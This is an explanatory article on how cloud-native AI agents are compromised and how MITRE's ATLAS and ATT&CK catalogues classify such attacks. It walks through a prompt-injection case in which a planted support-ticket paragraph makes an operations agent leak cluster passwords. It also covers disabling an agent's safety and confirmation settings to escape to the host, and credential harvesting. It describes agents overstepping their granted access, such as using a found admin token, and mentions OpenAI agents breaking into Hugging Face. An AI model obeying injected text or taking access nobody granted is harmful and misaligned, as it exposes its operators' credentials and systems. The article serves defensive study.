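# Attacks on Cloud-Native AI Agents and How Threat Taxonomies Classify Them

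## What is a cloud-native AI agent, and how can one be compromised?

A cloud-native AI agent is a program that runs in containers or on a managed cloud service and uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out through tools. A chatbot only returns text to a person, but an agent can also call tools, which are small programs that do things like search a database or restart a server. The model calls a tool by producing a request in a fixed format. Companies use these agents to write and deploy code and to maintain the machines it runs on. An agent needs credentials for this work, and anyone who takes control of the agent can use them.

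Defenders describe break-ins using shared catalogues that sort an attacker's behaviour into aims (tactics) and ways of achieving them (techniques). MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains two of the best known: ATT&CK, for attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. An attack on a cloud-native agent tends to fall under both, because it can start with a paragraph of text and end with a change to a company's servers.

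Agents with this sort of access are no longer rare. According to Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026), a survey by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks found that 99% of organisations use agents for autonomous or semi-autonomous actions in their development pipelines. Nearly three-quarters let agents modify code, deployment configuration or production environments. The 99% figure is so high that it probably includes some quite modest automation. The figure for modification rights is more informative, since an attacker would want an agent that has permission to change production. In the same survey, 43% of organisations had found agents or automated workflows running without security approval or oversight in the previous twelve months.

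### Where agents run

A container packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from other programs on the same machine. Kubernetes is open-source software that runs containers across a group of machines, called a Kubernetes cluster. The available figures on how much AI work runs on Kubernetes come from organisations with a stake in the answer, and they cover applications or container users, not agents.

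The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2026), which hosts the Kubernetes project, reported in January that 82% of container users in its annual survey run Kubernetes in production. Microsoft found from signals from its Defender for Cloud security customers that Kubernetes is emerging as the preferred layer for AI workloads, but gave no percentage.

Virtual machines carry 53% of production applications on average, according to *Virtual Machines, Agentic AI and the Mix of Workloads* (Lawson, 2026), a September 2026 survey of 492 practitioners for the Linux Foundation. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating-system kernel, whereas containers on one machine share a kernel. Many companies run their containers inside virtual machines. About a fifth of respondents already put AI workloads inside microVMs, small virtual machines that start quickly, and 30% plan to do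 so next year. The report is sponsored, and Broadcom, which sells the VMware line of virtual machine software, wrote the foreword, so the report's enthusiasm for virtual machines deserves some caution. Even on these numbers, most organisations do not yet isolate their AI workloads in microVMs, so it is still reasonable to picture an agent in a container in a Kubernetes cluster.

### From a support ticket to a changed cluster

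Suppose an online shop runs an operations agent that reads support tickets, queries the cluster that hosts the shop, and fixes simple faults. The agent has one tool for fetching and answering tickets and another for sending requests to the cluster. Similar agents are in use. For example, kagent, an open-source framework that Microsoft examined, comes with an agent that helps with cluster operations and accepts instructions in ordinary language.

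A customer reports that an online shop's checkout page has been failing since the morning. The program around the model assembles an input from the shop's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the text of the customer's ticket. The model responds with a request to list the state of the checkout service. The model can't execute the request itself, so the surrounding program does this and adds the result to the model's input as more text. The result shows that one component has run out of memory, and the model then requests a restart of that component. The cluster replaces it, the page works again, and the agent answers the customer.

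Several pieces of infrastructure made the restart possible, and each of them also determines what a hijacked version of the same agent could do.

The agent's container runs in a pod, the unit that Kubernetes schedules. A pod holds one or more containers that share a network address. Unless administrators have set rules against it, a pod can connect to every other pod over the cluster's internal network, including many that have nothing to do with support tickets. Each pod runs on a node, one of the cluster's machines. Unrelated applications often share a node, so an attacker who breaks out of the agent's container and onto the node (an escape to host) may reach those applications too.

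The agent reads or changes the cluster's state by sending a request to the Kubernetes API server, the control-plane interface through which people and programs create, change and authorise infrastructure. The server must establish who is making the request and whether that identity is allowed to make it.

Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* describes a service account as an identity for the processes that run in a pod. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains that each account belongs to one namespace, a named partition of the cluster, and that every new namespace comes with a default account. A process proves this identity with a token, a signed string that Kubernetes by default writes to a file inside the container. Other programs in the container can usually read that file too.

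Role-based access control (RBAC) determines what an account is allowed to do. An administrator writes a role, which lists permitted actions on particular kinds of resource, and then binds the role to an account. For convenience, whoever set up the shop's agent gave it a role that can restart the shop's services and read everything in its namespace, including the passwords that the shop's other programs use. To remove access to those passwords, the administrator would have to narrow the original grant, because another rule can only add permissions. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* states that there are no "deny" rules.

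The shop rents its machines from a cloud provider, whose management APIs form a second control plane with its own identities. If the checkout logs are in the provider's storage service, the agent needs a cloud role, which is a set of permissions that a program can take on when needed. The provider then issues temporary credentials that expire after minutes or hours. The large providers let a pod exchange its service account token for these credentials, so the shop does not have to store a permanent key in the container.

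Credential expiry helps protect against theft. Help Net Security reports that organisations in the Palo Alto survey take 2.5 days on average to revoke or replace compromised developer credentials, API keys or pipeline secrets, by which time a short-lived key would have expired. Expiry does much less against an attacker who steers the agent while it runs, because the platform keeps renewing the agent's credentials.

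The ticket agent can therefore reach beyond its two tools to the shop's namespace, the stored logs, and anything that passwords and keys found in either would unlock. This is called the reachable set, meaning everything a compromised identity can read or change, directly or through credentials it can obtain.

### Why prompt injection differs from an ordinary software flaw

Now a different ticket arrives, with a routine complaint followed by a paragraph worded like a note from the operations team. The paragraph asks the agent to collect the shop's stored passwords and include them in its answer. The surrounding program assembles the model's input as before. If the model treats the paragraph as an instruction, every later step works as designed. The tool call is well formed, the token is genuine, and a role permits the request, so the API server returns the passwords. The ticket system then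 delivers them to the attacker posing as a customer.

This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. An attacker can enter it directly or, as here, hide it in content the agent reads. The name suggests a comparison with SQL injection, one of the oldest flaws in web software. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this comparison is dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025.

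Programs use the language SQL to give commands to databases. In SQL injection, a poorly written website inserts whatever a visitor types into such a command, so a visitor who types a piece of SQL gets the database to execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database processes the two inputs differently, so it never interprets the visitor's text as a command, whatever it contains.

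A language model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's ticket as a single sequence of tokens (fragments of words), and it predicts the next token from all of them together. Developers can mark the ticket as data, train models to give priority to the operator's instructions, or scan the input for suspicious passages. David C sees these as ways of overlaying a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. They make a successful attack less likely but don't create a boundary between the two. He is most sceptical of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly.

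He says only that prompt injection may well never have a complete fix, which is a judgement about how current models work rather than a proof that no fix could exist. How often an injected ticket would succeed against a given model can't be determined from this argument and has to be measured. The argument does show that the shop cannot assume the kind of guarantee a parameterised query provides.

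David C prefers to treat the problem as a case of the confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. In the textbook example, a compiler on a shared computer has permission to write to the billing file because it records usage there. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills. Programmers can fix this by having the compiler check whether the user making each request has permission to do what it asks.

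The ticket agent is harder to repair. Its request reaches the API server under the agent's own identity, and nothing in the request shows that a stranger's text prompted it. The model also has no reliable way to distinguish whose words in its input carry authority. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy" and says that once a model can call tools, its owner should assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving those tools to the attacker. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between two developers, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Anyone can write to the shop's support desk, so under this rule the agent could not restart anything while processing a ticket. That would be safe, but it would remove most of the reason for having the agent.

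*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) calls the result "policy-level remote code execution". Remote code execution means running your own commands on someone else's machine, which normally requires a software bug. With an agent, injected text can achieve the same result through the agent's tools, even if none of them has a bug. The paper also describes attacks that change which tool a model selects but leave its final answer harmless, so a filter on the answers finds nothing. In the shop, the customer would get a polite reply about the checkout page while something else changed in the cluster. Nguyen and colleagues drafted their list of threats with generative AI, and an expert then reviewed it. The list is more useful as a source of names for threats than as evidence of how common they are.

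Unlike an ordinary software flaw, this one has no faulty line of code for a developer to patch. The attack is also hard to spot in the shop's logs, which show an authorised account doing permitted things. Sometimes the logs do not even identify the agent. In the Palo Alto survey, 53% of engineers recorded agents' actions under their own identities or personal access tokens.

### Ways in without injected text

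An attacker may not need prompt injection, although it gets most of the attention. Microsoft's researchers focused on what they call exploitable misconfigurations, where a service is open to the internet and has weak or missing authentication. Based on Defender signals, Microsoft attributes more than half of the attacks that exploited cloud-native workloads, including AI applications, to misconfiguration. The figure describes Microsoft's own customers, and the company sells a product that detects such mistakes, but the individual cases are concrete enough to support the point without the figure.

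The kagent framework is the closest to the shop's agent. Its standard installation keeps it off the internet but does not require users to log in. If an administrator exposed it, any stranger could ask the agent to start a highly privileged pod or hand over stored keys. The stranger would not need to disguise an instruction as data, because the agent accepts instructions from anyone who connects. Microsoft describes what exposure would allow and does not report an actual attack on kagent.

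The connections between agents and their tools are also weak points. Many agents connect to tools and data sources through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The protocol supports authorisation but does not enforce it, and Microsoft found that 15% of remote MCP servers gave access to sensitive internal data and operations without any authentication. Some exposed ticketing systems, personnel systems and private code. The insecure servers acted with their own authority instead of the caller's, which makes them confused deputies too. This is an older, fixable form of the problem in which the confusion does not involve a language model.

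Attackers have exploited the default Kubernetes installation of Mage AI, a platform for building data and AI pipelines. The installation exposed a web page to the internet without a login, and visitors could use it to run commands under a service account with nearly full control of the cluster. Microsoft observed the attacks and reported the problem to Mage AI, which has since made authentication the default. The attackers took over the program's identity without having to deceive a model, and they could do the same with an agent's service account.

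A last route is harder to classify. Willison (2026), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, discussed an incident in which a coding agent started a malicious program, detected the compromise and tried to stop it. The automatic safety check that had let the program start then blocked the clean-up command. A reader objected that the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website, and Willison agreed that this was closer to a confused environment than to classic prompt injection. The distinction matters for defence because a filter that looks for instructions hidden in web pages would have found none. Willison's advice to keep cloud credentials and access keys out of the agent's environment would limit the damage in either case.

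### Hijacked, hostile or out of bounds

News reports of an "AI agent attack" can refer to quite different events, and they often conflate them. The events differ in who directs the agent and whose agent it is.

In a hijacking, an outsider takes control of the victim's agent. Examples are the shop's ticket agent acting on the hostile paragraph in its input and an exposed kagent following a stranger's instructions. Only a hijacked agent is a "compromised agent" in the strict sense, because someone is directing it without the authority to do so.

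An attacker can also use their own agent to carry out an intrusion. The agent might enter the shop's cluster with a stolen key, survey it and choose the next step, work that a human intruder would once have done by hand. Defences against prompt injection would not help the shop, because the agent is doing what its user wants. The shop can be a victim even if it runs no AI itself.

An agent can also exceed its authorised scope with no outsider involved. Suppose the ticket agent lacks permission for a restart, finds an administrator's token in a configuration file and uses it to finish the job. The agent has then gained access that nobody granted it. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is an example, because the agents that broke in were OpenAI's and were taking part in a test of their hacking ability.

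What follows is mainly about the hijacked agent. The other cases provide evidence about the same infrastructure techniques, because the API server handles a request for stored passwords the same way whether it results from an injected ticket, a criminal's instructions or an overeager repair. An intrusion by an attacker's own agent can therefore show what a model can do with a service account, but evidence of how easily an outsider could hijack the shop's agent has to come from actual hijackings or tests of them.

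The cases can also be difficult to tell apart afterwards. An investigator with only the API server's log would see the same account making the same requests whether the agent was hijacked or overreached unprompted, because the difference lies in the text the model read. In the Palo Alto survey, 40% of companies had been unable even to reconstruct what an agent did.

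## How do MITRE's threat catalogues classify an attack?

MITRE's catalogues break an attack into separate behaviours and give each one a name and a number. If the online shop and a bank suffer the same kind of intrusion, their investigators can compare reports even though the two companies run different software. ATLAS follows the structure of the older ATT&CK, but the two catalogues cover different systems, and MITRE accepts different kinds of evidence for each.

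### Which catalogue covers what

MITRE (2026) described ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", so a technique usually enters the catalogue after someone has seen an attacker use it. ATT&CK has separate parts for mobile devices, industrial control systems and Enterprise systems. The Enterprise part applies to the shop because it covers cloud services and containers as well as Windows and Linux machines.

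MITRE publishes ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) as a website and a data file. The earliest case studies in version 2026.07 of that file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), date from 2020 and involve systems like malware detectors, a facial recognition service and GPT-2, an early language model. Entries for agents came later. ATLAS also includes techniques that only researchers have shown to work, so its standard for inclusion is lower than ATT&CK's.

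An investigator would need both ATLAS and ATT&CK to describe the support-ticket attack. In ATLAS, the paragraph hidden in the ticket is LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), specifically the indirect form (AML.T0051.001), because the text reaches the model in content it retrieves. The attacker delivered it through the public support desk, which fits Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093). The agent's request to the cluster is AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), and the reply that carries the passwords out is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086). The investigator would use ATT&CK's container techniques to describe what happened inside the cluster, where a service account read stored passwords.

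These labels overlap. AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) covers planting bad data where an agent's tools will retrieve it, and MITRE notes there that the same act may also count as prompt infiltration. A single paragraph in a ticket can therefore have several labels, so the number of techniques in an incident report is a poor measure of how elaborate the attack was.

### The parts of an ATLAS entry

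Version 2026.07 of ATLAS has 16 tactics. Fourteen refer to an ATT&CK tactic, such as Discovery or Exfiltration. The other two exist only in ATLAS. AI Model Access covers getting some form of access to a model, and AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a copy to practise on. ATLAS often defines the shared tactics more narrowly than ATT&CK does. For example, it defines Defense Evasion as avoiding AI-enabled security software, although a hijacked agent would also need to avoid ordinary security software.

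Some techniques have sub-techniques, which are narrower forms of them. AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110), for example, covers tools that pretend to do one thing and do another. It has three sub-techniques, which differ in where the attacker puts the malicious part:

- In Definition and Instructions (AML.T0110.000), it is in the description that tells the model what the tool is for.
- In Implementation (AML.T0110.001), it is in the tool's code. MITRE gives the example of an email tool that sends the requested message but secretly copies in the attacker.
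- In Runtime Response (AML.T0110.002), it is in the results that the tool returns to the model.

A defender who checks every tool description for hidden instructions would miss the email tool, because its description is accurate except that it omits the extra recipient. The attack also does not require the model to follow a malicious instruction.

Each technique also lists platforms. In ATLAS, platforms are kinds of AI (Predictive, Generative and Agentic) plus Enterprise, while in ATT&CK they are operating systems or environments such as Linux or Containers. The shared word can mislead anyone who merges the two datasets.

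An ATLAS entry can give the identifier of the equivalent ATT&CK technique, if there is one. A security team can then reuse detection rules it has already written, but the references need checking. In version 2026.07, Exploitation for Credential Access (AML.T0106) and Exploitation for Defense Evasion (AML.T0107) both refer to ATT&CK technique T1211. This looks like a copying error, because the first technique exploits a flaw to collect credentials and the second exploits one to get past a security feature. Many of the agent entries, including tool poisoning, have no ATT&CK reference.

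Mitigations have their own entries. For example, Segmentation of AI Agent Components (AML.M0032) involves putting security boundaries around an agent's tools and data sources. Each mitigation's entry also shows the stage of a system's life at which it applies, and whether it is a policy, a conventional security measure or one specific to AI.

Each ATLAS case study describes a particular attack, which MITRE labels an Incident or an Exercise. MITRE recorded an Exercise when Palo Alto Networks researchers evaded their own company's malware detector. Its Incidents include a case in which two people in China fooled a tax office's facial recognition system and collected $77 million through fake invoices. An Incident happened to a real organisation, but it did not necessarily involve a criminal. For example, MITRE gave that label to a case in which outside researchers got into a badly configured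 code repository at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company.

### What each maturity level requires

MITRE added a maturity field to ATLAS in version 5.0.0, in September 2025. The release notes, MITRE's *Updates* (2025), define maturity as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. A technique is Feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting. It is Demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised mock attack) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. It is Realized if a threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system.

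Tool poisoning has a sub-technique at each level of evidence. MITRE rates Runtime Response as Feasible, Definition and Instructions as Demonstrated, and Implementation as Realized. For Implementation, it cites a report by the security company Koi about a malicious email tool that attackers had distributed for use with MCP. MITRE also rates the parent technique as Realized, although only one of the three sub-techniques is. Someone who looked up only the parent could conclude that attackers already use all three.

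The scale does not measure frequency or harm. One incident is enough for a Realized rating, and more incidents do not change it. A lower rating is weak evidence that attackers avoid a technique, because it depends on what people have found and reported. This matters particularly for injected text, because a company's logs may show only an authorised account making permitted requests. Its investigators may then never learn that a ticket caused those requests, and ATLAS would have no incident to record.

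The rating is still useful for setting priorities. Cunningham and Dotter report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026) that the website now lets users filter techniques by it. A team with little time could start with the Realized techniques and then check which other techniques its own agents make easy.

### Escape to Host in both catalogues

ATLAS and ATT&CK each have an entry for Escape to Host, and the entries are similar enough to compare field by field. The ATLAS column below comes from version 2026.07, and the ATT&CK column comes from version 1.6 of MITRE's *Escape to Host* (2021), which was current in August 2026, before ATT&CK v20.

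| Field | ATLAS | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0105 | T1611 |
| Created | 30 January 2026 | 30 March 2021 |
| Last modified | 27 May 2026 | 24 October 2025 |
| Sub-techniques | None | None |
| Platforms | Enterprise | Containers, ESXi, Linux, Windows |
| Evidence | Maturity: Demonstrated | Five named groups, tools and malware families |
| Reference to the other catalogue | T1611 | None |
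| Routes described | Changing an agent's configuration | Weakly isolated containers, exposed management interfaces, software flaws |

The two definitions have identical wording and cover break-outs from both virtual machines and containers, but the entries describe different routes.

In T1611, the attacker exploits weak isolation. An administrator may have attached the host's file system to the container, or started the container in a privileged mode that removes most of its restrictions. The container may also have access to the interface that controls the host's other containers. Alternatively, the attacker may exploit a software flaw, including one in a hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. ESXi, in the list of platforms, is VMware's hypervisor. MITRE's examples include TeamTNT, a criminal group that deployed privileged containers that mounted the victim machine's file system,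 and Siloscape, malware that linked a Windows container to the host's main drive.

MITRE gives a different example in AML.T0105. An attacker could change an agent's configuration to disable its safety features or its requests for user confirmation, and then have the agent's tools run on the host instead of in the sandbox. Suppose a coding agent runs directly on a developer's computer, sends risky commands to a container, and asks the developer before running anything outside it. Both precautions are settings. If an attacker changes them, the agent runs the next command on the computer itself, even if the container has no flaw.

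This affects which defences help. The mitigations in T1611 include restricting what a container may ask of the operating system, using read-only containers, avoiding privileged ones and installing security patches, but none of these protects the agent's settings. T1611 also has a detection strategy, a type of entry MITRE introduced in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025). It covers unusual file-system mounts, privileged containers and odd system calls, followed by new processes on the host. In the coding agent's case, there might be no suspicious container activity, only a new process started by a program that routinely starts processes.

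ATLAS lists the change of settings as a separate technique, Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081). An investigator would record both techniques, and the earlier one may be easier to detect.

The shop's agent, by contrast, runs inside a pod, so changing its settings would not by itself put an attacker on the node. The attacker would still need one of the routes in T1611, unless some part of the agent ran outside the container. Anyone who applies AML.T0105 to an agent therefore needs to know where its tools run.

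AML.T0105 is rated only Demonstrated, although the ATT&CK examples, TeamTNT and Siloscape, were real threats. The difference arises because a Realized rating requires an incident against an AI-enabled system, while T1611 covers containers of every kind. The Demonstrated rating therefore does not mean that criminals have yet to use container escapes against other systems.

The platform field is harder to justify, because AML.T0105 lists only Enterprise even though its one detailed example concerns an AI agent. Anyone who searches the data file for Agentic AI techniques will therefore miss it. The record also lists no references, so the rating is difficult to check from the entry alone.

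MITRE has a third catalogue, D3FEND, which covers defensive measures and connects them to attacks through the files, processes and other objects that both involve. The D3FEND page for AML.T0105 (*Escape to Host*) repeats the ATLAS definition but does not yet list any of these objects. Defenders who start from the ATLAS entry will get more practical help by following its reference to T1611.

### How ATLAS came to cover agents

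Most of the agent entries are less than about a year old. Version 5.0.0, the September 2025 release that introduced maturity ratings, also added techniques that MITRE developed with Zenity, a company that secures AI agents. Zenity counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques and calls them the first in ATLAS to focus on agents. MITRE lists seven new techniques and eight new sub-techniques, for a total of 15. One of the 15 is a triggered form of prompt injection not specific to agents, which might explain the difference. After these additions, ATLAS contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies.

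The new entries covered attacks on the parts that an agent has and a simple chatbot may lack. They included planting text in an agent's memory, changing its configuration, taking credentials from that configuration and sending data out through its tools. MITRE also renamed an older technique, LLM Plugin Compromise, to AI Agent Tool Invocation. The new name better describes the shop's case, where the tools were not compromised and worked correctly on the attacker's behalf.

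On 27 October 2025, MITRE added a Lateral Movement tactic to ATLAS, which covers attackers using one system to gain control of another. Lateral Movement was the last of the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix to get an ATLAS counterpart. MITRE notes in its definition that agents can be valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

MITRE quickly added more agent techniques, according to the creation dates in the data file. In November 2025, it added entries for harvesting credentials (AML.T0098) and destroying data (AML.T0101) through an agent's tools. The January 2026 additions included Escape to Host, AI Agent (AML.T0108) and Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103). AML.T0108 covers attackers who use an agent already on the victim's system as a channel for remote control, while AML.T0103 covers attackers who launch their own agent inside the victim's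 environment. Of these two, only AML.T0108 involves a compromised agent in the strict sense. MITRE added tool poisoning in March and its three sub-techniques on 31 July.

MITRE also began using the catalogue to analyse new agent software soon after the software appeared. In February, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. MITRE matched attack patterns to ATLAS techniques and looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on and that defenders could therefore usefully block.

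Much of this work came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE started in 2024 with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. Cunningham and Dotter credit it with helping to develop or update the catalogue through over 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies. The project covered language models as well as agents, so these totals don't show how many entries concern agents.

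An outside index of the data file that MITRE (2026) released in May lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques, which is 35 more techniques than in version 5.0.0, about eight months earlier. The techniques cannot be counted from their identifiers because the numbering has gaps, such as the jump from AML.T0103 to AML.T0105.

MITRE used to release ATLAS updates irregularly, with three in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter report that releases are now monthly, and MITRE names the files by year and month. An incident report that cites "ATLAS" without a version will soon be ambiguous. For example, the entry for tool poisoning had no sub-techniques in June and three by the end of July, so two careful analysts could have classified the same malicious tool differently a few weeks apart.

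### What changed in ATT&CK in 2026

ATT&CK changes more slowly. MITRE's *Version History* shows major releases each April and October, with smaller ones in between that mostly correct errors. Both 2026 releases affect how defenders would classify an attack on an agent.

Version 19 of ATT&CK, released on 28 April, split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Making a hijacked agent's requests look like routine maintenance falls under Stealth, while using the agent to switch off the cluster's logging falls under Defense Impairment. Defenders need better log analysis to catch the first and an alert for when logs stop arriving to catch the second.

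The new tactics can mislead anyone who combines the catalogues. According to *MITRE*, a news page from the Taiwanese technology outlet iThome, Stealth kept the old identifier, TA0005, and Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112. The July ATLAS file still has a single Defense Evasion tactic, which refers to TA0005, and has no counterpart to Defense Impairment. A program that follows that reference will now file every Defense Evasion attack under Stealth, including attacks that disable a security tool.

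Hermes Codex, an unofficial analysis, reports that MITRE also merged Impair Defenses (T1562) into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685). Security teams often label their detection rules with technique numbers, so they should check any rule that uses T1562 against MITRE's own list.

Version 19 also introduced Social Engineering (T1684). The security vendor Positive Technologies, in *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), describes it as covering manipulation through any communication channel, including helpdesks, with Impersonation and Email Spoofing as sub-techniques. A hostile support ticket uses the same channel and may impersonate the operations team, but it deceives a model rather than an employee, so training staff to recognise impostors would not stop it. Hermes Codex presents version 19 as the point at which AI entered ATT&CK, with new techniques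 and campaigns that document attackers' use of AI. Positive Technologies sees less of a change, saying that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but leaves the underlying actions the same.

Version 20 followed on 13 October. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" in the Enterprise part, along with a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The wording suggests that MITRE distinguishes attacks on AI from attacks that use it, which is similar to distinguishing a hijacked agent from an intruder's own agent.

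*Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees's study guide for security exams, lists prompt injection as a new technique, one of nine additions in version 20. That count matches MITRE's own figures, which rose from 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in version 19 to 227 and 479 in version 20. The guide describes its entries in plain English, so "AI prompt injection" may not be the official title. Defenders can find the exact name and identifier in ATT&CK itself.

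If MITRE applied ATT&CK's usual standard to prompt injection, the new entry means that MITRE has seen attackers use it in real intrusions. The entry also makes the division between the catalogues less clear, since ATT&CK now covers an attack on a model as well as what the attacker does afterwards. An investigator working on the shop's ticket could soon have two numbers for the same hidden paragraph. The July ATLAS file came out before version 20, so it cannot link the two numbers. Until MITRE adds a link, teams that use both catalogues will have to record the match themselves.

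## How does ATLAS describe reconnaissance and lateral movement by a compromised agent?

ATLAS divides what is commonly called reconnaissance between two tactics. Reconnaissance (AML.TA0002) means gathering information to plan an operation, and Discovery (AML.TA0008) means learning about a system and its internal network after getting in. Nearly everything a compromised agent learns about its surroundings therefore belongs under Discovery. For example, an attacker who learns from the online shop's job adverts that an AI agent answers its support tickets is doing Reconnaissance. After taking over the agent, the attacker does Discovery by making it list the services in the cluster.

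Other writers use these terms more loosely. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, warning that a poisoned data source can turn a trusted agent into a channel for "internal reconnaissance". In ATLAS this would be Discovery. ATLAS's Reconnaissance tactic includes techniques like Search Open Websites/Domains (AML.T0095), which an attacker carries out mostly on sites where the shop keeps no logs. The shop has a better chance of seeing Discovery, because a hijacked agent does it with the shop's own tools.

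The line ATLAS draws between Reconnaissance and Discovery does not always follow the timing of an attack. In one case study (AML.CS0067), researchers tested Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent when someone opens an issue or posts a comment on GitHub. They first studied the software's code, which MITRE records as Reconnaissance. They then worked out which tools the agent had and which events would start it. MITRE records both findings as Discovery, although the researchers had not yet sent the agent anything. The label seems to depend more on what they learned (the agent's configuration) than on when they learned it.

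Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Gather RAG-Indexed Targets (AML.T0064) covers finding out which documents those are. ATLAS places this technique under Reconnaissance, even though an attacker can carry it out by talking to the system. Two analysts could easily assign the same act to different tactics, so technique numbers are a safer basis than tactics for comparing their reports.

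### How an attacker learns what an agent can reach

The ATLAS data file lists each technique's tactics outside the technique's own entry, in a separate list of relationships near the end of the file, where each technique "achieves" one or more tactics. A program that loads only the technique entries will miss this information. The tables here follow the relationships in version 2026.07. They omit five Discovery techniques for studying models, their outputs and their files, which matter less for an agent.

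| Tactic | Technique | Maturity | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Discover AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0084) | Demonstrated | Reads an agent's settings, or asks the agent about them |
| Discovery | Embedded Knowledge (AML.T0084.000) | Demonstrated | Finds out which data sources the agent can read |
| Discovery | Tool Definitions (AML.T0084.001) | Demonstrated | Finds out which tools the agent can call |
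| Discovery | Activation Triggers (AML.T0084.002) | Demonstrated | Finds out which events start the agent, such as an incoming email |
| Discovery | Call Chains (AML.T0084.003) | Demonstrated | Looks for places where the agent's program would execute text from a user or a model as code |
| Discovery | Discover LLM System Information (AML.T0069) | Demonstrated | Learns the model's standing instructions, or the keywords and markers that have a special meaning in its input |
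| Discovery | Cloud Service Discovery (AML.T0075) | Realized | Lists the cloud services in use, including AI models and security and logging services |
| Discovery | Process Discovery (AML.T0089) | Demonstrated | Lists the programs running on a machine to find AI software |
| Credential Access | Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055) | Realized | Searches a system for passwords and keys left in files or settings |
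| Credential Access | RAG Credential Harvesting (AML.T0082) | Demonstrated | Gets a model to return credentials from the company documents it can search |
| Credential Access | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083) | Demonstrated | Copies keys for other services out of an agent's settings |
| Credential Access | OS Credential Dumping (AML.T0090) | Demonstrated | Extracts credentials from a machine's memory or caches |
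| Credential Access | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098) | Demonstrated | Uses an agent's tools to look for credentials in places like code repositories, shared documents and email |
| Credential Access | Exploitation for Credential Access (AML.T0106) | Demonstrated | Uses a software flaw to collect credentials |
| Credential Access | Steal Web Session Cookie (AML.T0113) | Demonstrated | Takes the data that keeps a user logged in to a web application |

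An attacker can do some of this just by talking to the agent. For AML.T0084, MITRE gives the example of asking an agent which tools it has access to. The shop's agent could answer without calling any tool, because the program around the model already puts a description of each tool in the model's input. The Kubernetes API server would receive no request to log. The only trace would be the reply in the ticket system, where few companies would look for signs of an intrusion.

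The two Realized ratings provide little evidence about hijacked agents. For Cloud Service Discovery, MITRE cites a report by the security company Sysdig about attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to find out which hosted AI models they could access. With those credentials, they did not need to take over an agent. Unsecured Credentials is an old technique that covers any key left in a readable place. The techniques that involve an agent's settings, tools or searchable documents are all rated only Demonstrated.

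### From one system to the next

The techniques in the next table let an attacker gain more permissions, access another system, or keep sending commands to a compromised system (Command and Control).

| Tactic | Technique | Maturity | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege Escalation | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Demonstrated | Uses tools that the agent can call and the attacker cannot |
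| Privilege Escalation | LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) | Realized | Gets a model to ignore its safety limits, for example so that it calls a tool for the attacker |
| Privilege Escalation | Escape to Host (AML.T0105) | Demonstrated | Breaks out of a container or virtual machine |
| Lateral Movement | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Demonstrated | Acts on another system through a tool that connects to it |
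| Lateral Movement | Use Alternate Authentication Material (AML.T0091) | Demonstrated | Enters another system with something other than a normal login, such as a token |
| Lateral Movement | Application Access Token (AML.T0091.000) | Demonstrated | Makes requests as a user or program by presenting its stolen token |
| Lateral Movement | Web Session Cookie (AML.T0091.001) | Demonstrated | Continues another user's session with a stolen cookie |
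| Lateral Movement | Phishing (AML.T0052) | Realized | Sends deceptive messages to people to gain access |
| Lateral Movement | Spearphishing via Social Engineering LLM (AML.T0052.000) | Demonstrated | Has a language model conduct the deceptive conversation |
| Lateral Movement | Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001) | Feasible | Imitates a trusted person's voice or face |
| Command and Control | AI Agent (AML.T0108) | Demonstrated | Has an agent on the victim's system fetch and carry out commands |
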